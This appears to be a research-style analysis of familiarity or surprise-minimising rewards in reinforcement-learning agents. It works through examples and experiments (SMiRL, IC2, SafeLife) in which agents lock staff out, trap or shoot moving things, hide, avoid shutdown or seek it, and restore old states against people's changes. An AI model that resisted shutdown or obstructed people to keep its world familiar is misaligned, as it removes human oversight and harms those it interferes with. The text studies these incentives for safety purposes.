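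The effect was much weaker when the agent had to create patterns near spawners. Disruption of yellow cells stayed at about 0.1 until the penalty reached 1.5. At that penalty, disruption rose to 0.27 and the agent completed only 3% of its task. So a preference for the starting state doesn't always make an agent resist change, perhaps because some agents never learn how. If the familiarity reference were based on grids with active spawners, yellow cells might count as normal, and the agent would have much less reason to remove them.

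## Would a familiarity reward give an agent reason to stop the world from changing?

The SafeLife agents that destroyed yellow cells were penalized for every cell that differed from its starting value, regardless of what had changed it. A familiarity reward, log p(s), likewise depends only on the state of the world and not on how it came about, so an agent loses reward when someone else makes the world less familiar.

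In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) considered penalising an agent for the distance between the present state and the initial one. They predicted that the agent would "resist any other source of change", including natural processes and the actions of other agents. A familiarity reward with a fixed reference can be equivalent to such a penalty, so their prediction applies to it too. Krakovna and colleagues later saw this behaviour under related penalties, in the gridworld where an agent took a dish away from a hungry person.

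Amodei and colleagues didn't estimate how strong the incentive would be. An agent that loses a little reward from other people's changes may still leave people alone if interfering would lose it more reward.

### The price of locking the doors

In an invented example, a robot works in a warehouse with two possible layouts. The reference distribution gives the old layout a probability of 0.9 and a new, harmless layout a probability of 0.1. At each step, there is a 20% chance that the staff will permanently switch to the new layout. At the start, the robot can lock the doors to keep the staff out, but it loses 1 unit of task reward if it does. Its total reward at each step is its task reward plus w log p(s), where w is the weight of familiarity.

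The new layout lowers the robot's reward by 2.197w per step. If the robot maximizes only its next-step reward, leaving the doors open lowers that reward by 0.2 × 2.197w on average, or 0.44w. Locking them therefore increases its expected reward only if w is above 2.28.

The effect is much larger over ten steps. The probability that the staff have switched by step t is 1 − 0.8^t, and adding these probabilities gives an average of 6.43 steps in the new layout. Leaving the doors open then lowers the agent's expected reward by 14.1w, so locking them gives the agent more reward at any weight above 0.07.

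| Steps the robot counts | Average steps in the new layout | Cost of open doors | Weight above which locking pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.44w | 2.28 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.23w | 0.81 |
| 5 | 2.31 | 5.08w | 0.20 |
| 10 | 6.43 | 14.1w | 0.07 |
| 100 | 96 | 211w | 0.005 |

The reward function is the same in every row, and only the robot's foresight differs. At a weight of 0.5, a robot that looks two steps ahead leaves the doors open, while one that looks five steps ahead locks them. The formal test for interference sets the task reward to zero. Under that test, the robot has an incentive to lock the doors at every positive weight, because doing so forfeits no task reward.

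*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes hidden incentives from revealed ones. An incentive is present if some behaviour would increase the agent's performance. It is hidden if the agent wouldn't learn that behaviour even with unlimited training, and revealed if it would. At a weight of 0.5, locking the doors increases performance over ten steps, so the incentive is present, but it is hidden from a robot that counts only one step.

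Krueger and colleagues also found that training an agent only on immediate reward does not guarantee that it will be short-sighted. In one of their tests, an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. Cooperating lowers its reward now but raises its reward at the next step, so an agent trained only on immediate reward should never learn to cooperate. Some did when the researchers added population-based training, which runs several learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst performers with copies of the best. This favours learners that do well over many steps, even though the reward is unchanged. Agents trained with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, also learned to cooperate in some cases.

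SDC, OSR, SCAS and DASP judge familiarity only one step ahead. Agents trained with them might stop behaving well if developers changed how they train or select agents, even if the familiarity term stayed the same.

### Putting the old layout back

Suppose the staff have already switched to the new layout, ten steps remain, and the robot can move the shelves back by giving up 1 unit of task reward. If the staff have the same 20% chance of switching again at each step, the robot will spend an average of only 3.57 steps in the old layout. Those steps are worth 7.8w, so moving the shelves back increases its total reward only if the weight w is above 0.13.

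If the robot also gives up another unit of reward to lock the doors, it keeps the old layout for all ten steps. Doing both adds 22.0w of familiarity reward, which is a net gain when the weight w is above 0.09. At a weight of 0.1, the robot would therefore restore the old layout only if it could also keep the staff from changing it again.

The calculation doesn't depend on which layout is better for people. If the staff moved the shelves to clear a fire exit, the robot would have the same reason to move them back. Including the new layout's benefits in the task reward helps only if they are large enough. With a weight of 0.5 and a horizon of ten steps, the new layout would have to add about 0.94 units of task reward per step before the robot stopped locking the doors. A clear fire exit might add nothing to the task reward until there was a fire.

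Amodei and colleagues argue that side effects are probably bad on average because they disrupt a status quo that may reflect what people want. This is a good reason for the robot to be careful about its own changes, but a poor reason for it to resist the staff, because their decision to move the shelves is more recent evidence of what they want than the old records are.

The same problem arises if the state includes people's habits or opinions. Krueger and colleagues distinguish an agent that has no incentive to change people's preferences from one that has an incentive to preserve them. They often prefer the agent with no incentive, because people should remain free to change their minds in response to good arguments. A familiarity reward that covers people's preferences gives the agent an incentive to preserve them.

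Designers have wanted this kind of stability in some applications. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) describes an agent that tries to influence office workers' energy use. Its reward is an energy term plus a weighted familiarity term, the same form as the warehouse robot's. According to the paper, the familiarity term is equivalent to an incentive to minimise day-to-day changes in people's energy use, which spares them from coping with an unstable system. But the term would also lower the agent's reward if a worker started coming in at a different time for good reasons.

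### Routine changes and lasting ones

Whether the agent resists a change also depends on whether its reference is fixed or running. Suppose the warehouse alternates daily between two layouts. A fixed reference based on records of this rotation gives each layout a probability of 0.5. The robot receives a reward of log 0.5, or −0.693, in either layout, so it gains nothing by stopping the rotation.

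A robot with a running reference can gain from stopping the rotation of warehouse layouts. If the warehouse stays in one layout, that layout becomes steadily more familiar, and its log-probability rises towards zero. Stopping the rotation eventually gives the robot almost 0.693 more reward per day, even though it could already predict the layout perfectly.

*Information is Power* (2021) contrasts an agent that only wants to be certain about the state of the world with one that minimises the entropy of the states it visits. The first will gather information and may make its surroundings more predictable, but it won't resist predictable changes after that. The second will also try to prevent the world from changing. The paper suggests this might be an advantage, because it speculates that such agents will generally learn more complex behaviour. Berseth and colleagues likewise designed their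 reward to make agents in unstable environments reach a stable set of states and keep acting to stay there.

With a running reference, the robot's reason to undo a lasting change fades over time. If the robot has seen the old layout on 90 days and the new one on 10, the two become equally familiar after 80 more days in the new layout, and the robot then has no reason to prefer the old one. With a fixed reference, that reason never fades. But even with a running reference, the robot may try to restore the old layout long before the 80 days have passed, and if it succeeds, the new layout won't become as familiar as the old one.

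### Clinginess

A reward that scores changes instead of states can create similar incentives. In 2018, Turner proposed an impact measure called whitelisting, which penalises every kind of change that doesn't occur in a set of training examples. The agent divides the world into objects and tracks what each one probably is. If it was almost sure that an object was a vase and is now almost sure that the object is a pile of shards, it receives a penalty, unless the examples include vases turning into shards.

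Whitelisting penalizes the agent for any change missing from the examples. This is meant to cover even harms that designers haven't thought of. Whitelisting is close to a familiarity reward, but it measures how familiar a change is rather than how familiar a state is.

Turner described agents with this penalty as clingy, meaning that they have reason to stop other people from causing certain effects as well as to avoid causing them themselves. A clingy agent is penalized for a broken vase even if the vase's owner breaks it. If the penalty is large enough, the agent's best option may be to put the vase, or even the owner, in some kind of protected stasis before starting its task. One commenter considered this the most damaging flaw in the proposal. Whitelisting could make an otherwise safe agent dangerous, which a safeguard should not do.

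Whitelisting would also give the warehouse robot a reason to lock the doors. Suppose the examples don't include a move to the new layout, and the robot receives a penalty P if one occurs. The move has an 89% chance of happening within ten steps, so giving up 1 unit of reward to lock the doors is worthwhile if P is above about 1.12.

A familiarity reward creates a more persistent incentive to interfere than whitelisting does. After the staff have moved the shelves, a whitelisting robot has already received its penalty and gains nothing by moving them back. If that move isn't in the examples either, the robot would be penalized again. A familiarity reward penalizes the robot for every step in the new layout, so the robot always has something to gain from restoring the old one.

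Turner tried to remove clinginess by penalizing the agent only for effects it was responsible for. The agent would identify these by comparing its plan with a simulation in which it did nothing and people still behaved as they would have in response to the plan. This removes the agent's reason to restrain people, but it also lets the agent avoid the penalty by getting people to cause the effects for it. Turner came to doubt that any simple rule could distinguish manipulating a person from doing something that the person then reacts to.

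### Would the agent let people switch it off?

If an agent has a reason to stop people from changing things, it might also resist being switched off, which is a large change to its own situation. Whether it does can depend on details its designers may not have thought about.

Suppose the warehouse stays in its old layout for ten steps, the robot has no task reward, and w is 1. The robot can stay on or switch itself off at the start. The table compares three ways of scoring these options.

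| Scoring rule | Staying on | Switching off | Better option for the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| log p(s), with 0 for every step after shutdown | −1.05 | 0 | Switching off |
| p(s), with 0 for every step after shutdown | +9 | 0 | Staying on |
| log p(s), with "off" as a state of probability 0.001 | −1.05 | −69.1 | Staying on |

All three rules rank the two layouts in the same order, but they differ on shutdown. The first rule uses log-probabilities, which are negative, so an ending worth zero is better than any familiar state. The second uses probabilities, which are positive, so the same ending is worse. The third counts being off as another state, and a very unfamiliar one. The off state could easily end up unfamiliar by accident, since an agent's training data usually come from times when it was running.

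Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, prove a general version of this result for an idealised agent that knows exactly how its environment works. They define death as the point after which the agent makes no more observations and takes no more actions, and show that this is equivalent to entering a state with a reward of zero forever. If rewards are never negative, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain death, provided some alternative has a positive value. If rewards are always negative, it takes a fatal action as soon as one is available. Subtracting 1 from every reward, so that rewards range from −1 to 0 instead of from 0 to 1, is enough to reverse its behaviour, even though adding the same constant to every reward normally makes no difference to what an agent prefers.

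With continuous quantities, the unit of measurement can decide whether the robot prefers to switch itself off. Suppose the warehouse's temperature follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2°C. At the most common temperature, the probability density is about 0.2 per degree, and its logarithm is −1.61. If a programmer records the temperature in tens of degrees instead, the density is about 2 and its logarithm is +0.69. The robot would prefer to switch itself off in the first case and to stay on in the second.

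Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues found the same effect in trained agents in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018). They studied methods that reward an agent for resembling an expert. A discriminator D estimates how likely a step is to have come from the expert's demonstrations, so the reward measures how familiar each state and action is against a fixed reference. One common reward formula, −log(1 − D), is always positive, while another, log D, is always negative.

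The positive formula can reward an agent for never finishing. Kostrikov and colleagues show this in a task where the expert moves from a start state to a middle state and then to the goal, which ends the task. The first move earns 0.3 and the last earns 0.477. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that follows the expert earns 0.77 in total. If it goes back from the middle state to the start once before finishing, it earns nothing for the backward step but collects the reward for the first move again, for a total of 1.06. So the agent earns more by looping near the expert's states than by copying the expert.

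In simulation, a robot arm trained with the positive formula failed completely at tasks it was supposed to finish quickly, even with 600 expert demonstrations. The same formula helped Hopper, the one-legged robot, which earns a bonus for every step it takes without falling. Hopper reached about a third of the expert's score even when the discriminator was untrained and always output 0.5. That output carried no information about the expert, but the constant positive reward it produced was enough to teach Hopper not to fall.

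Mostly negative rewards have the opposite effect. Early in training, agents often ended their episodes quickly to avoid further penalties. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls these two tendencies survival bias and termination bias. *DERAIL* (2020) includes two simple tests for them. Every step earns +1 in one test and −1 in the other, and the agent can end the episode early.

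Kostrikov and colleagues solve the problem by learning a reward for the state that follows the end of an episode, based on whether the expert's demonstrations also ended there. With a familiarity reward, this method would make a shutdown acceptable to the agent if similar shutdowns were common in the data. An emergency shutdown for a new reason might still look unfamiliar.

Designers could also try to use termination bias. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest giving an agent negative rewards so that it destroys itself once it is competent enough to do so, before it becomes dangerous. They acknowledge that an agent seeking its own destruction would also be a safety risk. A robot rewarded with log p(s) would have a stronger reason to switch off as conditions became stranger, so in a flooded hospital it could shut down and leave patients without help.

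This preference for switching off is also weak under normal conditions. At a weight of 0.1, the robot loses only about 0.011 per step in the old layout, so even a small task reward gives it a reason to stay on. If the robot also counts what happens to the warehouse after it shuts down, it would lose the same 14.1w as before over the next ten steps, because it couldn't lock the doors. It would then have a reason to stay on to protect the old layout, whatever value designers gave to being off.

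### Goals that training leaves open

These calculations assume that the agent's goal is the reward its designers wrote down. But an agent may learn a different goal that leads to the same behaviour in training. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) prove in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* that, under certain assumptions, most of these goals would make the agent avoid shutdown in a new situation.

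The argument compares pairs of goals. Suppose one goal gives the agent 10 units for being switched off, which can happen only once, and 1 unit for each visit to a storeroom, which it can visit five times. The agent earns 10 by switching off and 5 by staying on, so it switches off. If the two rewards are swapped, switching off earns 1 and staying on earns 50, so the agent stays on. If neither state occurred in training, both goals fit the training data equally well.

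If the agent can return repeatedly to any of n new states, each goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that don't, so at least n/(n + 1) of the goals favour staying on. With nine such states, that is at least 90%. Krakovna and Kramar assume that training picks one of the compatible goals at random, that the agent cares enough about the future for repeated visits to count, and that it can't return to any state from its training.

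They also assume that no reward is negative, which a reward of log p(s) violates. Suppose being off is worth −10 and each of five storeroom visits is worth −3. The agent loses 10 by switching off and 15 by staying on, so it switches off. After the swap, it loses 3 by switching off and 50 by staying on, so it still switches off. The argument fails with negative rewards because repeated visits make staying on worse.

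If training never includes a shutdown, adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which behaviour is best. An agent trained on log p(s) might therefore learn a goal equivalent to log p(s) + 5, which is positive in all but very rare states. The two goals lead to opposite decisions about shutdown, but we can't tell from the training data which one the agent has learned.

The theorem is also a poor fit for agents that can still return to familiar states, which is the main situation familiarity rewards are designed for. Krakovna and Kramar didn't train any agents, so their result is a reason to test for shutdown avoidance but doesn't measure how often it occurs.

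### Treating a means as an end

Designers mostly want an agent to stay in familiar states because things tend to go well there. A familiarity reward makes the agent pursue familiarity for its own sake rather than as a means to good results. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows how badly this kind of mistake can turn out.

Their main example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, worth 0. At each step there, it has a small probability ε of moving to an instrumental state, which is worth −1 but gives access to the goal. The goal is worth a large amount M, and the agent returns to the common state after reaching it. The agent can also choose to stay in the instrumental state forever.

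Suppose M is 100 and ε is 0.01. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. Suppose the designers then mistakenly give the agent 5 units for being in the instrumental state, because it leads towards the goal. The agent can collect 5 per step by staying there, but only 1.03 per step by completing the cycle. It therefore never reaches the goal, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible result.

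Marklund and colleagues prove that even a slight mistake of this kind can lead the agent to the worst result. They consider reward functions that mix the true reward of each state with its value, meaning the reward expected to follow. However small the share of value, the worst result occurs if M is large enough and ε is small enough. They also show that a common way of learning rewards from people's choices can produce a reward function that consists entirely of value, because people choose partly based on what they expect to happen later.

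A related failure occurred in the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an agent had to use a ladder on its way to a key. Its learned reward was high for climbing the ladder, and the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

A familiarity reward, however, depends on how often a state occurs, not on what usually follows it, so it isn't the same kind of mixture. In the three-state example, a person who pursued the goal properly would spend about 98% of the time in the common state and 1% in each of the others. A familiarity reward based on that person's records would make the instrumental state very unattractive. If the familiarity reward's weight were above about 10.7, the agent would stay in the common state and earn a true reward of 0. At lower weights, it would pursue the goal as intended.

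So the theorem doesn't show that a slight preference for familiarity leads to the worst result. Its more general point still applies, since an agent can collect a reward for a means again and again, while the end may be rare or disruptive. If a warehouse has to rearrange its shelves once a year to handle a large delivery, a robot that earns a familiarity reward every day could have a reason to obstruct the delivery. The theorem would apply more closely if designers learned the value of familiar states from people's choices. If staff choose the old layout because they expect work to go smoothly there, the robot may end up being rewarded for the layout itself.

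Marklund and colleagues also describe how this mistake could lead an agent to avoid shutdown. If people want the agent to shut down and reward it for steps in that direction, it may stay on to keep collecting those rewards. The researchers present this only as a possibility, and note that their main theorem covers only the three-state example.

### When interfering pays

In the simplest case, an agent gains by blocking a change if

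w × Δ × N > c

where Δ is how much the change would lower the log-probability of the state, N is the average number of steps in the changed state that the agent could prevent within its horizon, and c is the cost of interfering.

N depends on the agent's influence over other people as well as its foresight. If locked doors only halved the staff's chance of switching layouts, from 20% to 10% per step, locking them would prevent 2.29 steps in the new layout instead of 6.43. The robot would then gain from locking the doors only at weights above 0.20, instead of 0.07. A robot that can't affect the staff at all has no incentive to interfere, whatever the weight. The simulated robots in the state correction experiments were in this position.

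Δ depends on what the agent's model includes in the state. If p(s) covers only the position of the robot's own body, a new layout lowers the reward only if it forces the robot into unusual positions. If the model scores only actions, the layout itself doesn't lower the reward. Amodei and colleagues point out that the representation may determine whether a spinning fan counts as a constant environment or a constantly changing one. If it counts as constantly changing, the robot might have a reason to unplug the fan.

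Including more of the world in the state can protect people, because interfering with them may be unfamiliar too. Suppose the records also show whether the doors are locked, and they are locked only 10% of the time, whichever layout is in use. Locking them would reduce the robot's reward by 2.197w at every step, or 22.0w over ten steps, to avoid a loss of 14.1w, so it would not be worthwhile at any weight. But if the doors were locked half the time, locking them would not reduce familiarity, and the robot would do it at any weight above 0.07, as before. As with Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, the incentive then favours routine ways of obstructing people.

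Choosing a small w doesn't avoid the problem, because the weight must also be large enough to make the robot careful about its own actions. Suppose the robot could earn 1 unit of task reward by switching to the new layout itself. The staff might have made the switch anyway, so switching at the start lowers the robot's familiarity reward by only 7.8w compared with leaving everything alone. Leaving everything alone is better for the robot than switching only if w is above 0.13, but locking the doors is better than leaving everything alone whenever w is above 0.07. The robot therefore changes the layout itself when w is below 0.09 and locks the staff out when w is above 0.09, and no weight makes it leave everything alone.

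A suitable weight exists only if interfering reduces the robot's reward enough. If locking the doors reduced it by 3 units instead of 1, the robot would leave both the layout and the staff alone at any weight between 0.13 and 0.21.

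## What have agents rewarded for familiarity done in experiments?

The calculation about locked doors assumed that the warehouse robot would find the best way to keep its surroundings familiar. Two groups of researchers have trained agents with familiarity as all or most of their reward and observed which strategies the agents learned. Some agents hid from whatever was changing around them, while others stopped it from changing.

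### A reward that depends on the episode so far

SMiRL, the agent that Berseth and colleagues built, updates its model of what is familiar as it goes, so the same state can earn −2.303 early in an episode and −0.105 later. Standard reinforcement learning methods assume that a state always earns the same reward, so the researchers gave SMiRL an augmented state made up of its current observation, the parameters of its model and the number of steps so far. The agent can use the number of steps to work out how much one more observation would change what counts as familiar. It can then learn to act now in ways that make later states familiar.

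In Tetris, the model records how often a block has filled each of the board's 40 squares. If a square has been full 10% of the time, leaving it empty gives a reward of −0.105 and filling it gives −2.303. New pieces keep arriving at random, so the agent can keep the board looking the same only by clearing rows. After 3,000 rounds of training, SMiRL played almost perfectly and never lost, matching an agent trained on the game's own penalty for losing. Agents rewarded for novelty built increasingly varied patterns of blocks, and their scores got worse. These results are averages over six training runs.

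SMiRL also learned to dodge fireballs in the shooting game Doom, again over six runs. In other tests, with 12 runs each, it controlled a simulated two-legged robot. Its model fitted a bell curve to each joint angle and speed. Halving the typical variation in one of them raises the reward by about 0.693 per step, so the robot gets more reward by holding still. When it started out sliding towards a cliff, it learned to brace itself against the ground at the edge. It also learned to stay on a narrow pedestal while random forces pushed it and boxes hit it. The novelty-seeking agents jumped off the cliff and the pedestal.

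SMiRL's careful play doesn't show that the reward made it value survival. In Doom, it learned to end the game as soon as possible, because the next game would begin in a similar state. In Tetris, it could lose quickly by piling its pieces into a single tower, which kept the boards it saw very similar. This resembles termination bias, since the log-probability of a Tetris board is never positive. To prevent this, the researchers made the agent invulnerable in Doom. In Tetris, they reset the board after a loss but kept the agent's record and continued the episode, so the agent could no longer end it by losing.

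They also measured how varied each agent's states were, compared with those of an agent acting at random. The table gives the difference in entropy, averaged over three runs. A negative number means the agent's states were less varied than the random agent's. The scale depends on the game, so only figures in the same row can be compared.

| Game | Novelty-seeking agent | SMiRL |
|---|---|---|
| Tetris | +1.5 | −11.9 |
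| Doom, *TakeCover* | −1.2 | −7.3 |
| Doom, *DefendTheLine* | −0.3 | −43.1 |
| Assault | +11.3 | −56.9 |
| Carnival | +20.4 | −23.1 |
| Berzerk | +17.2 | −2.9 |
| River Raid | −5.5 | +5.8 |

Berseth and colleagues chose the first three games because trouble arises in them whatever the agent does. The other four are Atari games, and the researchers expected SMiRL to do poorly on most Atari games. In River Raid, its states were more varied than those of random play, so rewarding an agent for familiarity doesn't guarantee that it will stay in familiar states. In Carnival, it reduced the number of moving objects, while in Assault it hid on the left of the screen but was good at shooting ships.

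### Putting up with surprise

Berseth and colleagues used a simulated haunted house to test whether an agent would accept early surprise, as their shelter-building robot must. Enemies chase the agent but can't follow it into a safe room. The doors leading to that room move between episodes, so finding them is surprising. The trained agent searched for the doors anyway. Its surprise was higher than necessary early in the episode and much lower afterwards.

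However, SMiRL alone didn't explore enough to reach the safe room, even though the familiarity reward made the room worth reaching. The researchers had to add a bonus for visiting places where the agent had rarely been. A more capable agent might work out that such a room exists without having visited it, in which case its lack of curiosity would offer less protection against long-term plans.

### Starting from someone else's data

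SMiRL normally begins each episode with an empty record. In two tests, the researchers filled the record in advance, which makes SMiRL's running reference more like a fixed one.

In Tetris, researchers supplied a board with a box pattern or a checkerboard, and the agent arranged its pieces to resemble it. They show example boards but don't give a score. Still, of these experiments, this one comes closest to the prediction that an agent with a fixed reference would push its surroundings towards the conditions in its data, because the agent built a familiar board instead of waiting for one to appear.

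In the other test, the two-legged robot received eight recordings of walking, each 256 steps long, and a task reward for walking. It learned faster and fell less often than a robot with the same familiarity and task rewards but no recordings. The recordings contain 2,048 states in all, so they would still make up about 80% of the robot's record after it walked for 500 steps.

Berseth and colleagues suggest that surprise minimisation might also help with badly specified rewards, by discouraging unusual behaviour that the designer probably didn't intend. They didn't test this, and a running reference seems poorly suited to it. If a car in the traffic simulator blocked an on-ramp from the start of an episode, the blocked ramp would soon become the most familiar thing in the record. Starting the record with 2,048 states of ordinary driving would help at first, but after 2,048 steps of blocking,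 half the record would be of the blocked ramp.

The researchers also added the SMiRL reward to ordinary task rewards, at a similar scale. The agents learned faster, and on the harder tasks they fell or died much less often. But the researchers expected the added reward to help where the task calls for avoiding unpredictable events such as falls. We can't tell from these results what an agent would do if its task required it to make its surroundings less familiar.

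### Keeping track of what is out of sight

An agent that sees only part of its world can reduce its surprise by looking away. If its model covers only what it sees, a blank wall is very familiar, even when a lot is happening out of view.

In *Information is Power*, Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues try to close this loophole. Their agent, IC2, uses camera images to form a belief, meaning a probability distribution over the state of its whole environment, including objects it can't currently see. It then compares this belief with the average of its beliefs so far in the episode:

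r = E_q[log q̄(z)] − E_q[log q(z)] = −KL(q‖q̄)

Here q is the current belief, q̄ is the average belief and z is a state of the environment. The first term is a familiarity reward applied to beliefs, which the researchers also tested on its own and called "niche creation". The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, which encourages the agent to look for more things to control.

Suppose a box bounces around a room, and the agent's average belief gives the box a 90% chance of being on the left and a 10% chance of being on the right.

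| Current belief | Niche creation | IC2 |
|---|---|---|
| The box is on the left | −0.105 | −0.105 |
| The box is on the right | −2.303 | −2.303 |
| The box is out of sight and equally likely to be on either side | −1.204 | −0.511 |

Looking away no longer removes the penalty for an unpredictable box. But if the agent freezes the box on the left, it can look wherever it likes and still know where the box is, and its reward rises towards zero as its average belief settles on that position. The paper gives the example of an agent outdoors that fences in a goat, since a fenced goat can't wander far.

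The agent has no reason to control an object that its model leaves out. Rhinehart and colleagues therefore trained a second policy to seek out whatever the model predicted badly, and used what that policy observed to improve the model.

### Freezing, trapping and shooting

They tested several rewards in three simulated environments.

| Environment | What changes | What the agent can do about it |
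|---|---|---|
| *TwoRoom* | Particles move around one room, while the other room is empty | Freeze nearby particles permanently |
| *DefendTheCenter*, in Doom | Monsters close in on the agent, which can turn but not walk away | Shoot them |
| *OneRoomCapture3D* | A box bounces around a large room | Freeze it, or pin it against a wall |

In the larger version of *TwoRoom*, the agent sees a 5×5 patch of a 15×15 grid that contains five particles. The researchers trained each method three times, for 5 million steps in each environment, and then ran 50 test episodes per trained agent, or 150 per method. They measured control by the share of particles frozen, the number of monsters killed and the share of time the box was trapped. Only one agent, trained on the Doom score for comparison, received a task reward.

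IC2 was one of the two best methods at controlling the environments. It sought out the particles and froze them, usually froze the box, and turned steadily in one direction while shooting monsters. In several cases it did nearly as well as comparison agents that had privileged information or the true task reward. When Rhinehart and colleagues applied SMiRL to the camera images, the agent tended to hide. In *TwoRoom*, it often went to the empty room and left the particles moving.

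The other successful method combined niche creation with a reward for gaining information. Its agents tended to trap the box by standing close to it, so that it bounced between them and the wall at every step. The researchers think these agents didn't freeze the box because a moving one kept supplying information. An agent rewarded for information alone generally found the moving objects and watched them without interfering.

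Niche creation alone led to a mix of control and hiding. In Doom, the agent shot the monsters it could see at the start, then kept turning slightly left and right so that its view stayed on the area it had just cleared. IC2, which adds a bonus for uncertainty to niche creation, killed more monsters, and the researchers attribute the difference to that bonus.

These experiments closely match the formal test for an interference incentive, because the agents had no task reward and the particles would have kept moving by default. The agents learned to stop the particles, so the incentive appears in trained agents as well as in theory.

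The results are weaker evidence of how strong the incentive is. The agent gave up almost nothing by freezing a particle, and nobody in the simulation wanted the particles to move. In Doom, the agent could only turn or shoot, so shooting was its only way to affect a monster. With three training runs per method, the ranking of similar methods is also uncertain.

Rhinehart and colleagues warn against using such rewards in some settings. If several robots with this reward shared an environment, each would probably learn to trap or disable the others, because a disabled robot is easier to predict. In an environment with living things, an agent without safeguards "may learn to trap or destroy them", unless it expected cooperation to reduce its uncertainty more. They didn't test these situations, but the prediction follows directly from what the agents did to particles and boxes.

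SMiRL was useless in these environments because it hid, but it also didn't interfere with anything else. IC2 interferes because its model of the world represents the particles as still moving when it can't see them. A familiarity reward might therefore look harmless in an agent with a poor model of the world, then cause interference once the model improves.

### The dark room

Researchers in neuroscience and philosophy discussed agents that hide from surprise before anyone trained SMiRL. The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle holds that living things act to keep their sensations unsurprising by minimizing free energy, an upper bound on surprise that they can calculate from their sensations and their model of the world. Critics asked why, if this is true, animals don't find a dark room and stay there.

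Thornton, Friston and Clark debated this dark-room problem in a dialogue in 2012. Thornton, an information theorist, argued that if surprise depends only on how often the agent has received each sensation, the agent should go to the nearest dark room and never leave. If surprise instead depends on how the agent interprets its sensations, he argued, some interpretation will make almost any behaviour count as avoiding surprise, so the principle doesn't explain much.

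Friston replies that surprise always depends on the agent's model. In his notation, a dark room minimises H(s), the entropy of sensations by themselves, while the principle concerns H(s|m), the average surprise of sensations s under a model m. An animal that evolved to expect a varied environment would find a dark room surprising and leave, while animals that evolved to live in caves stay in them. Similarly, someone who arrives for a football match and finds the ground empty will be surprised, even though there is little to see.

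This reply depends on the model's expectations being hard to change, as they are when evolution has shaped them. A familiarity reward would therefore need a fixed reference. Suppose a hospital ward is busy half the time and quiet half the time, while a storeroom is always dark. A robot whose reference is a running record of the states it has visited spends 10 steps in the ward and then 90 in the storeroom. The storeroom now makes up 90% of its record and earns −0.105 per step. A long stay in the ward would earn about −0.693 per step, so the robot earns more by staying in the storeroom.

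If the robot has a fixed reference that assigns a probability of 49.5% each to the busy ward and the quiet ward, and 1% to the storeroom, it earns about −0.703 in the ward and −4.605 in the storeroom, no matter how long it stays. It can't raise its reward by hiding longer in the storeroom, so it should go back to the ward. But if someone has rebuilt the ward in the meantime, the robot has no very familiar place to return to. It can earn the full reward again only by restoring the old ward, which gives it a reason to interfere.

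It doesn't remove hiding entirely, because log p(s) is highest for the most common state in the data. Suppose the records show the robot on its charging dock 60% of the time, in the ward when it is busy 20% of the time, and in the ward when it is quiet 20% of the time. The robot gets −0.511 on the dock and −1.609 in either ward state, so it would spend all its time charging.

Clark, the philosopher in the dialogue, still worries that the principle may be compatible with too many ways of life. *The Problems with Prediction* raises a related concern about whether anyone can specify which environment, other than the dark room, such an agent's actions lead it to occupy. Evolution and experience determine this for living things, but a designer has to determine it by choosing the data, and the reward formula doesn't specify which data to choose.

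### Making the world fit the model

In active inference, the part of the free-energy framework that deals with action, an organism whose prediction is wrong can either revise the prediction or change the world to match it. Buckley, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *The free energy principle for action and perception*, explain that an expectation that can't be revised works as a desire. For example, an organism that always expects a certain temperature will act to keep its surroundings at that temperature.

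The mathematics is also close to that of a familiarity reward. Bruineberg, Rietveld and colleagues (2018), in *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems*, score a plan π by

G(π) = KL(Q(o|π)‖P(o)) + ambiguity

and the agent favours plans with a low score. Here Q(o|π) is the distribution of observations o that the agent predicts if it follows the plan, and P(o) is the distribution it prefers. Ambiguity is the uncertainty that would remain about observations even if the agent knew the state of the world. If the agent is certain that a plan leads to a particular observation, the first term equals −log P(o). Minimising it is then the same as maximising a familiarity reward with a fixed reference. The ambiguity term gives the agent a further reason to learn about its surroundings, which SMiRL lacks.

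An agent that prefers familiar states has been compared to a crooked scientist, who changes the world to make a hypothesis come true instead of testing it. For example, someone under a shower that is too hot turns the tap until the water feels the way they expected, rather than just concluding that it is hot.

Biologists call it niche construction when organisms alter their environment in ways that help them survive. Earthworms, for instance, change the structure and chemistry of the soil they live in. Bruineberg and colleagues describe two extremes, in which an agent learns if only its expectations can change and constructs a niche if only its environment can. Most cases lie in between, and the outcome depends on how readily the expectations and the environment each change.

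One experiment simulated an agent in a maze of 8×8 squares. The agent started in one corner, expected to reach another and expected not to step on closed squares, although it could only see the square it was on. In one set of four trials, it first headed straight for its target, then learned to avoid closed squares, and by the third trial had found the shortest open path. In other simulations, the agent also changed the maze by walking across it, much as people who cut across a park wear a path into the grass.

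SMiRL is nearer the first extreme because its reference keeps updating, so the agent can get used to new conditions. An agent with a fixed reference is at the second extreme whenever it can change its surroundings. How rigid an environment is depends partly on the agent. A warehouse is much less rigid for a robot that can move shelves than for one that can't, so a more capable agent with the same fixed reference has more to gain from niche construction.

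An agent's niche can also include other minds. Vasil, Badcock and colleagues (2019) argue in *A World unto Itself* that people use communication to align their mental states as a normal part of cooperating, which makes their shared environment easier to predict.

### Small agents in empty worlds

The agents in both sets of experiments were small. SMiRL's network for Tetris had layers of 128, 64 and 32 units, and IC2 chose its actions with a two-layer network of 128 units. Neither agent was a language model, and neither had learned about the world from text. They found their strategies by trial and error over many short episodes. An agent that already understands its environment might interfere in ways that these agents could not have discovered, or might foresee that people would object.

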